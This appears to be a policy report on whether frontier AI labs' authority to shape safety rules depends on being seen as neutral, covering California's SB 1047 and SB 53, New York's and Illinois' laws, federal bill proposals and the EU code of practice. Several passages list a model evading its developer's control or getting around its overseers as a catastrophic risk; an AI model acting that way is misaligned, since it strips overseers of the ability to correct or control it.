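# Frontier AI labs as standard-setters: does their authority depend on being seen as neutral?

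## Standards, legitimacy and neutrality: the ideas the cases need

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They have also developed much of the early practice for testing and restraining these systems. They typically set it out in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Governments, legislatures and standards bodies have since had to decide whether to build on this work, change it or reject it. The labs have a stake in the outcome because they sell the products that the rules would restrain. It is therefore plausible that a lab can set standards for others only as long as they see it as neutral.

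Disagreement over who should write the rules came early. In August 2023 three American advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, released a plan called "Zero Trust AI Governance", a name borrowed from computer networks that trust no user by default. Two months later OpenAI published its own approach to the risks of frontier AI, in answer to a UK government request for voluntary commitments. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, compared five proposals, including these two, partly on who would do the governing. Under OpenAI's approach, OpenAI would do most of it. Its own teams would research the risks, filter the training data and monitor models after release, with a deployment board shared with Microsoft and some outside testers. The advocacy groups gave the work to federal agencies, Congress and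 independent auditors with full access to company data, and they required developers to prove compliance.

### Who sets a rule, and how it spreads

The word "standard" has a narrow and a wide sense. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), a study based on interviews with 50 experts who write or use AI standards, gives both. ISO and IEC, two of the main international standards organisations, define a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus for common and repeated use. The political scientists Büthe and Mattli include any rule from an expert body that prescribes the quality or performance of a practice or product, whether it is binding in law or only in practice. Roberts and Ziosi use the narrow sense to keep their study manageable. This report uses the wide sense because the narrow one would exclude nearly everything the labs have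 written. Here, a standard is a stated rule or benchmark of good practice that people expect others to follow, whether or not the law requires it.

In that sense a single company can set a standard by example. So can an industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium that publishes technical reports on AI safety, or MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes benchmarks. Formal organisations like ISO have national members and elaborate consensus procedures, and take 18 to 36 months to produce a standard. Government agencies write standards too. Several countries' AI safety institutes publish guidance and tests that, according to Roberts and Ziosi, often work like formal standards in practice. Legislatures can also enact rules directly.

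Rules also spread from one of these rule-makers to another. The easiest way is imitation. One lab publishes a policy, its rivals publish something similar, and eventually a lab without one is expected to explain why. Contracts can also spread rules. Black's *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (2008), a study of regulators that often have no state behind them, describes the Equator Principles, sustainable development norms that many banks write into their loans for dams and pipelines. No organisation issues or interprets the principles. The banks enforce them on themselves and their borrowers, at least in the initial loan documents. A dominant customer can similarly require its suppliers to be certified, although Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work well for AI, because the same models are used in so many industries that no single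 buyer has much leverage.

Law offers two more ways for a standard to take hold. A statute or regulator can refer to a standard that someone else wrote, which makes a voluntary document nearly obligatory. The EU's AI Act does this by presuming that a company complies if it follows the relevant European standards. The legislature can also copy the standard's content into the statute itself. Whichever way a standard takes hold, someone other than its author has to agree to adopt it, and the author's authority consists in getting that agreement.

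Companies need little persuading to follow standards they depend on to operate. Railways, for example, adopt a common gauge because trains cannot run without one. Safety standards instead deal with externalities, which are harms that fall on people other than the company causing them. Roberts and Ziosi point out that such standards usually need a push from regulators, customers or reputation. A lab that publishes a safety rule therefore cannot rely on its rivals to adopt it for convenience. They need some other reason, and their view of the lab may be part of it.

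### Legitimacy depends on the audience

In rule-making, legitimacy is an audience's acceptance that a body has the right to set the rule. It differs from compliance, because a company may obey a regulator to avoid large fines even if it thinks the regulator has no right to regulate it.

Most researchers start from Suchman's (1995) definition of legitimacy in *Managing Legitimacy*: a general perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within some shared system of norms and beliefs. Suchman separates three grounds for that perception. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, moral legitimacy on approval of what the organisation does and how, and cognitive legitimacy on the sense that the arrangement is natural or that nothing else would make sense. A lab might have any of these. A rival may accept its framework because copying it takes little effort,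 a legislator because she thinks the lab is sincere about the danger, and an official because he cannot imagine who else would know how to run the tests. Black, in the same line of research, adds that pragmatic acceptance is the easiest to lose and cognitive acceptance the hardest.

In Black's account, a regulator needs acceptance both from those it governs and from those on whose behalf it claims to govern. These audiences can accept the same body for unrelated reasons. Many suppliers support the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, because certified timber sells, while many consumers support it because they care about forests. Audiences can also accept a body in one role and reject it in another. Black cites the legal scholar Michael Froomkin's argument that ICANN, which regulates internet domain names, can legitimately coordinate technical matters but not make wider policy,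 because too few people can take part in its decisions. Similarly, people might trust a lab to say how to test a model for a dangerous capability but deny that it should decide how much danger the public must put up with.

A regulator's audiences sometimes make conflicting demands. The companies it regulates often want technical experts or their own representatives on its main board, while campaigners and governments want a broader membership. ICANN kept changing its membership and procedures, partly to satisfy such demands, and according to one account that Black reports, it ended up with little legitimacy among any of its audiences.

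Accounting is the case in Black's article that most resembles the labs' situation. The International Accounting Standards Board is a private body of experts. The EU wrote the board's standards into European law, and the United States signalled that it would recognise them. In return, both wanted a new monitoring body to strengthen oversight in the public interest and to represent investors. They did not consider expertise in accountancy a sufficient ground for legitimacy. Expertise was evidently enough to get the standards adopted, though, since the EU had taken them up before it got the oversight it wanted. The example supports the ideas that expertise gives a private body influence and that governments eventually want more than expertise.

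### Looking neutral, being independent, and writing a fair rule

Perceived neutrality is an audience's belief, true or not, that a rule-maker does not favour its own interest or side. Favouring an interest is different from favouring a side. One audience may suspect a lab of writing rules that protect its sales, while another may suspect it of pursuing a political programme.

Independence is the absence of ties, such as money, staff, ownership or the power to dismiss, between a rule-maker or assessor and those it judges. It is a matter of fact that an outsider can in principle establish from contracts, accounts and employment records. To learn whether an audience perceives neutrality, however, one has to ask the audience or watch what it does. Fairness is a property of the rule itself, so one can judge it from the rule's text and effects, including who bears the burdens and who gets the protection,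 without knowing who drafted it.

Any of these can occur without the others. An assessor who has never taken a lab's money may still design a useless test, and a lab with a great deal to gain may write the same rule its harshest critics would have written. Formal standards organisations can look more neutral than their membership would suggest. ISO and IEC give each country one vote, and Roberts and Ziosi found that their established procedures earn them a generally strong reputation with governments and industry. Yet several interviewees described large technology companies as very influential there. Some said these companies place experts on several national committees at once, and so affect more than one country's vote. One contrasted people whom the companies pay to work on standards 80 hours a week with civil society experts who struggle to find five. OpenAI, by contrast, was largely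 absent. These are insiders' impressions, and they come from a study of standards on bias in language models. The researchers had to rely on interviews because there is little public data on who drafts what, and for the same reason outsiders would have trouble noticing the influence.

Research on other industries describes the same gap between appearance and fact. *Legitimacy in the Literature* (Stephens, 2025), a review of work on companies and carbon emissions, distinguishes perceived legitimacy from legitimacy based on what organisations actually do, and notes the risk of greenwashing. The reverse can also happen in AI, when an audience distrusts an assessor who has no ties to the labs.

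### What counts as capture

The usual charge against rules that began with the labs is regulatory capture, the steering of public rules or regulators toward the interests of the regulated industry. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though the phrase is now associated with it.

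Stigler argued that control over who may enter an industry is worth more to its existing firms than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. He expected every industry with enough political power to seek that control. He also showed how a rule with a respectable purpose can hold back a competitor. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the railway. Damage to the roads cannot explain the difference. The corresponding suspicion about AI is that an expensive safety test, which a large lab can easily afford, would hold back small developers as the payload limit held back truckers.

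A suspicion of this kind is easier to form than to prove. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that scholars have been far too quick to find capture wherever an industry benefits from a rule. Stigler had told researchers to infer a law's purpose from its effects, but almost any regulation benefits somebody, so researchers who look for winners nearly always find them. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission could be made useful to the railways. Later writers repeatedly quoted the letter as evidence that the railways had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only that one interested observer predicted they could.

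Carpenter and Moss's own test is stricter. Anyone who alleges capture should set out an account of the public interest that others could challenge, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift. Showing that the industry influenced a rule or benefited from it is not enough, since the benefit might come from a mistake, from coincidence, or from a rule that also serves the public. Carpenter and Moss also grade capture by its results. It is strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency, and weak if the industry's influence has made the regulation worse but still better than nothing. Because this scale measures a rule's effects and not its origin, even a regulator who set out wholly to serve the industry could produce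 a case of weak capture, provided the public was still better off than with no regulation.

Carpenter and Moss accept that the stricter test will miss some real cases because it insists on proof of intent. It is also hard to apply to the labs' early work. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one can look for the public interest in the statutes a legislature has passed and check whether policy has drifted from them. Many of the labs' documents came before any statute on the subject, so that check was not available. A lab that writes a safety framework for itself has not captured anyone. The question of capture arises once a public body adopts the framework, and answering it means comparing the framework with the rule that body would otherwise have made, which nobody can observe.

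### The claim and three rivals

This report examines the claim that a lab's authority to set standards depends on others seeing it as neutral. The claim is more plausible if it means that audiences will tolerate a lab's known interest as long as they believe it did not shape the rule. The stricter version, in which any known interest disqualifies a lab, could hardly be true, since everybody knows that the labs sell AI and governments have used their work anyway. On the more plausible version, evidence that the interest did shape the rule should damage a lab's authority. Such evidence might be a threshold that moves when a product is due for release, or a supposedly separate assessor who turns out to depend on the lab's money.

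If the neutrality claim is right, the lab should lose support when such evidence comes out, even though the rule hasn't changed. If it then hands the rule to a body that people see as disinterested, it should regain some of that support.

One rival explanation is that others follow the labs because the labs know most. They have the models, the test results and many of the people who can interpret them. In that case, evidence of bias should by itself do little harm to a lab's authority, and evidence of incompetence would do more. Officials would complain about the bias but keep using the lab's work until they had a comparably competent alternative, perhaps a government testing centre.

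Another explanation is that people accept a rule because the process behind it was open. In a negotiation, people expect to see the drafts, to be able to object and to get an answer, but they don't expect the participants to be neutral. A lab's partiality would then matter if the lab had hidden it or bypassed the procedure to act on it, and the remedy would be to reopen the process rather than replace the lab as author. This explanation works less well for people who could not take part even in an open process. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in formal standards work.

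The third rival explanation is that a lab's rule spreads because a government, a large customer or a group of dominant firms has chosen it, and fails because one of them has refused it. If so, exposure matters only if it changes the interests of whoever made the choice. Support should rise and fall with elections, contracts and rivalries, and even a body that everyone considers neutral could suddenly lose its position.

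In practice the explanations are hard to tell apart, especially neutrality and power. A government that wants to reject a lab for other reasons can cite the lab's partiality as a pretext, so its stated reasons prove little. Its treatment of other companies is better evidence. If it rejects one lab as partial but accepts another with the same commercial interest, partiality was probably not the reason, or at least not commercial partiality.

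### Form and substance

It also matters how much of a lab's work a government adopts. A legislature adopts only the form of a safety framework when it requires every lab to have one and publish it but leaves each lab to write its own content. It adopts the substance when it specifies which capabilities a lab has to test for, at what threshold it has to act, and what it must then do.

Who has reason to worry about partiality depends on what the law adopts. If one lab's thresholds become law, its competitors have to follow choices that may happen to suit that lab's models. If the law adopts only the form of the lab's framework, competitors have less to fear because they will write their own. The public and regulators then have more reason to worry, because they have to rely on each company's judgement about itself.

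A standard can look complete and still leave the substance open. Roberts and Ziosi compare AI with shipping containers, where a standard that sets dimensions and performance requirements gives a manufacturer enough information to build and test one. A standard for advanced AI may require a company to evaluate its models without specifying how, so somebody has to write a more detailed specification. Roberts and Ziosi recommend that formal bodies keep to the general procedures and leave this detail to industry consortia and AI safety institutes, which are faster and work more closely with the labs. That may well be practical, but the institutions that look neutral would then set the general procedures while people close to the companies wrote much of the substance.

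Adopting the form alone may still change how an organisation behaves, though the research Black draws on points both ways. An organisation asked to account for itself may build a respectable structure for outsiders to look at and keep its real activities separate. Or it may find it hard to keep telling a story about itself that its own staff can see is untrue, and change its conduct to match the story.

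## State laws built on the companies' own safety frameworks

The safety framework began in 2023 as a voluntary policy, and by the summer of 2026 three American states had made it a legal duty. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of "responsible scaling". Under this approach, a company should work out in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for its existing safeguards, and should stop building more powerful models if it reaches that point before it has better safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, sorting models into safety levels, attaching safeguards to each level and promising to pause if the safeguards fell behind.

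OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own versions within a year. In May 2024, around an international summit in Seoul, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). That year METR compared 12 of these policies and found that nine set capability thresholds and eight included conditions for halting development (cited in Anterola and colleagues, 2026).

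Rivals did not need to see Anthropic as neutral, because they copied the format of its policy but wrote their own thresholds for how much danger was too much.

### The bill that California's governor vetoed

California's first bill went well beyond the format. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, from 2024, covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a developer would have had to set up a safety programme before training such a model and assess its risks, subject to outside audit, before using or releasing it. A new state Division of Frontier Models would have overseen the process. Companies running large computer clusters would have had to identify their customers and be able to cut off the training of an advanced model. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom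 vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that developers would also have had to be able to switch off the models they controlled.

In a letter that July, Anthropic made its support conditional on changes to the bill. It asked legislators to drop "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state give companies detailed safety rules and punish violations before any harm had occurred. Anthropic wanted companies to design their own safety protocols and be held responsible if a catastrophe followed. Wiener amended the bill in August and said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. The amendments removed the new division and narrowed pre-harm enforcement, but gave another state agency the power to set binding requirements for auditors, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California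 AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Anthropic (2024) still disliked that power, but now thought the bill could do real good, partly because courts would consider the quality of a company's protocol when assessing its liability for harm.

So a company with an open interest in the outcome got much of what it asked for. Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in AI.

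Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that the bill, by covering only the largest and most expensive models, could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) also objects that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

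These are objections to the bill's design, and Newsom did not complain that a lab had helped to shape it. His objection about size cannot fully explain the veto, because the law he signed a year later also singles out the largest models. That law differs mainly in how much it demands of their developers. Perceived neutrality explains little about the veto. Opposition from three of the largest developers may explain more, but his message does not show how much weight he gave it.

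### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, also Wiener's bill, in September 2025. In the meantime he had convened a working group of academic experts, and the legislature endorsed the group's principles in the act's opening findings. The labs' practice therefore had the support of people who looked more disinterested than the labs when it reached the legislature. In the policy database AGORA's copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature also credits the major developers with having already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". But it finds that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public, and gives this as its reason for making the reports mandatory.

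The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It deals only with catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

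A large developer has to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters:

1. drawing on national, international and industry standards;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
3. applying safeguards;
4. reviewing those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. using outside assessors;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft;
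8. responding to serious incidents;
9. making sure that its own staff carry all this out;
10. managing the risks of in-house use, including a model that gets around its overseers.

Because the act's wording is "describes how", it requires a company to have thresholds, for example, but lets the company choose them. The other duties work the same way.

| Matter | What the act fixes | What the company decides |
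|---|---|---|
| Framework | The ten matters it has to cover | The thresholds, tests and safeguards, and how far to use outside assessors |
| Changes to the framework | A yearly review, and publication with a justification within 30 days of a material change | What to change; no official has to approve it |
| Release of a new model | A public report that summarises the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Which assessments to run, and what to redact for security or as a trade secret, with an explanation |
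| In-house use | Summaries of risk assessments for the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months | A different reasonable schedule, if it informs the office in writing |
| Serious incidents | A report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Very little, because the act defines the incidents |
| Violations | A penalty of up to $1 million each, in a suit that only the Attorney General can bring | Part of what counts as a violation, because breaking its own framework is one |

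No provision forbids a company from releasing a model above a given level of risk or requires it to pause. The legislature adopted the documentation requirements from the Seoul commitments but left out the promise to stop. The state can enforce a pause pledge only while a company keeps one in its statutory framework. Even then, it is legally unclear what would count as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The maximum penalty is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer class.

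Other parts of the act suggest that the legislature did not take the companies' good faith for granted. The act bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger or a violation to the authorities. These precautions are sensible if the companies are expected to be partial. They fit better with the view that legislators used the labs' work for its expertise rather than its neutrality, and one of the findings mentions leveraging "industry expertise". The legislature also adopted only the form of the labs' frameworks, which made it easier to rely on a partial source.

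Industry power may also have played a part. In a 2026 statement reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had played a key role in SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Amodei is an interested party, but his account is at least consistent with the law's text, which has no equivalent of the link between protocols and liability that Anthropic had praised in SB 1047.

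### New York and Illinois follow

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *California's SB 53*, and two of them soon used it as one. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that it placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that they replaced a test based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue threshold, and cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, so that a first violation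 can now cost a company $1 million and a later one $3 million. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

The New York law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. That power could matter more than the law's present text, because the department could in time write some of what the companies now write for themselves.

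Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law on the same template. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A compliance audit can reveal that a company broke its framework, but it does little to strengthen a framework that promises almost nothing.

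Before signing the bill, Governor JB Pritzker said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation, Capitol News Illinois reported. The bill itself was built around a format that the labs had devised, but he evidently saw no contradiction. He treated the lack of a law as the sign of industry influence, and he said he wanted rules to benefit both industry and the public.

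SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). The New York law and most of the Illinois one take effect on January 1, 2027, and the Illinois audits begin a year later.

### What the frameworks actually promise

These laws leave the content of the frameworks to the companies, so the laws' value depends on what the companies write. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover whether a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and whether it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

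The researchers then calculated that a company adopting the best practice of any of the twelve on each criterion would score 54 per cent. Some company had already written down every practice that counts toward that score, which answers the objection that the criteria ask for the impossible. The gap between the combined score and the median was widest in governance, at 75 per cent against 20. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them. Most avoided firm commitments, even about pausing development, by using phrases such as "may consider".

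The scores have limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. They measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. The scoring involves judgement, and the criteria build on an earlier proposal whose lead author also worked on this study. A median of 18 is also less worrying if you doubt that AI companies should be run like nuclear plants. But the frameworks' vagueness matters however they are scored, because a regulator can't enforce a promise that no conduct would clearly break. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own learning than for outsiders to hold it to account.

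The thresholds also differ between companies. Anterola and colleagues compared those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July 2026. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, such as automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold but not Google DeepMind's. OpenAI also has a "Critical" level with no equivalent at the other two companies, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

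The researchers propose to translate such wording into a common unit, the expected harm per year. For each type of attack it is

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm when it does. The harm to attribute to AI is the figure with the model minus the figure without it, added up over all types of attack. To take invented numbers, suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million. If a model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the harm becomes $600 million, of which $400 million is due to the model. A further multiplier adjusts for access, since a model that anyone can download may do more harm than one behind a company's filters.

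With a measure like this, a legislature could set one minimum for every company and let companies be stricter if they wished. But the measure is not ready to be written into law. Anterola and colleagues describe their own cyber figures as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. For AI that automates AI research, they suggest watching for a break in the pace of progress instead. So the state laws may leave thresholds to the companies partly because nobody outside the companies could yet defend a better set.

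### When the author revises the standard

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which dropped the earlier pledge to pause. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode describes the change as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anterola and colleagues found a smaller retreat. Version 2.2 had named cyberattacks as a possible danger and put off deciding on a threshold, and version 3.0 dropped the category without deciding on one. Anthropic still tests for cyberattack abilities, but the policy no longer commits it to add safeguards based on the results.

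One argument for the change doesn't depend on Anthropic's commercial interest. The company calls safety "a collective action problem", in which the overall risk depends on several developers. If one developer pauses and the rest carry on, the public may be no safer, and the most cautious company has lost its influence. Google DeepMind and OpenAI make similar points about other developers in their own frameworks. But a company that merely wanted to keep selling would make the same argument. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that outsiders cannot easily tell a justified revision from a weakening, and that if every company measures its risk against its competitors', all of them could relax together.

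SB 53 only partly solves this problem. A company must publish and justify any material change to its statutory framework, but it can still make the change. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their boldest promises out of that framework, because the state can fine them for breaking promises in it but not those in a separate policy. Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with nothing binding about in-house use of its models. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defends both this document and the new policy as necessary for flexibility.

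New York completed its amendments in March and Illinois enacted its law in July, both after Anthropic, the first lab to write a safety framework, had relaxed its own. This is some evidence against the claim that a lab's authority depends on seeming neutral, since one would then expect lawmakers to lose interest in the format. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because neither state had adopted Anthropic's thresholds or its pause pledge, so neither lost anything when Anthropic changed them. The rewrite would have been much harder to ignore if a statute had incorporated the policy itself.

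### The attempts to make it federal law

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a national law. Under its proposal, which it called "reverse federalism", Congress would adopt the common core of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then stop states from regulating the same risks. OpenAI also asked for yearly independent audits and for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to evaluate each frontier model before release. The blueprint says that democratic governments should make the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace of AI.

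Much of the press commentary asked why OpenAI had written the plan. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, instead asks whether it would work. Her main worry is that Congress could override state laws at once, before methods exist for measuring several of the risks, which might leave some years without a working state or federal law. CAISI would develop those methods together with the companies it is meant to measure. Even with those methods, CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The audits would test whether a lab had followed its own framework, and the lab would write its own public reports and choose what to leave out.

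Khan's criticism would apply whoever had written the text, but she does identify places where the labs' interests might affect it. The blueprint includes a promise not to hold back start-ups, but it doesn't specify where the threshold lies or who pays for the tests. Depending on those details, the tests could become what she calls a tollbooth for any firm trying to reach the frontier, an effect that Stigler's account of regulation would predict. She also suggests that, with only about five frontier labs to assess, the government might do the work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

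Anthropic published its own framework eight days later, proposing that the government should be able to block or reverse dangerous releases. Over the following months it turned this into a draft bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. *Politico* published a leaked copy on October 16. According to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The labs could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result.

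Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin noted that the bill did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The bill would override the three state laws and never allow Commerce to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, leaving only Congress able to tighten the rules.

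The critics connected these terms to Anthropic's interests. Hashim thought the draft read like the company's business winning out over its stated concern for safety. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules against anyone. He was harder on Anthropic because it claims to exist for the sake of safety, and wrote that he would have expected such a bill from opponents of regulation. Anthropic was "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab" (Gold 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*), so it had a reputation to lose with these critics.

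Bullock was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other labs had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill that would license the evaluators. He also pointed out that someone who took safety seriously might still limit the government's emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic had reason for such distrust, because in June the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But the suspension also gave Anthropic a self-interested reason to want those limits, and we can't tell from the text alone which motive produced them.

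Anthropic partly gave way. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the June framework into legal language and left out some newer ideas. In the statement Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino said that federal law should override state safety laws only if it is very strong. He promised new wording to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also argued that some members of Congress will not vote for a bill that leaves the states entirely free. Mowshowitz answered that the draft was nowhere near a very strong federal standard. Amodei later conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

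This episode is the best support in the framework's history for the claim that a lab's authority depends on being seen as neutral. Safety advocates had long known that Anthropic sells AI, and many had still given it credit. They turned against this draft once they believed that particular clauses served the company's interest. Yet they objected mostly to what the clauses would do, and would presumably have opposed the same bill from a university. Anthropic's authorship also made them feel betrayed, and suspicious of its private circulation of the text.

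On November 5, Baker Botts still described the text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals (*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Congress had passed none of them by the end of that month. President Trump had ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but no federal statute overrides those laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan was by then rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she co-sponsored, to displace only weaker state laws, and might go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor. Her version would let states keep adding requirements to the labs' format, as Illinois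 did with its audits.

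## The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI

American legislators wrote their laws around documents that the labs already had, but the European Union started with the law. Its AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, created duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, and the European Commission then appointed outside experts to spell out how a company could meet them. The Commission published the resulting General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on July 10, 2025. The code's safety chapter has a lot in common with the labs' own frameworks, but a company that breaches the Act's duties can face a large fine whether or not it signed the code.

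### The law behind the code

A developer's duties depend largely on how much computing power went into training its model. The developer of a model on the EU market has to meet transparency requirements and have a policy for respecting copyright if training took more than 10^23 operations, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The law classes models above 10^25 operations as a systemic risk and adds safety duties. The Commission can also put a model in this class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The computing threshold for these safety duties is a tenth of the one in California's law.

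Articles 53 and 55 of the Act contain these duties but give little detail on how to carry them out. The code provides that detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) derives each of that chapter's main commitments from Article 55.

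Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act either way. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission says that it and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, have confirmed that the code is an adequate tool for doing so. A company that signs can therefore rely on the code to show the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, that it meets its duties. However, the code's opening objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A harmonised standard would give more protection, because a company that follows one is presumed to comply.

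### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

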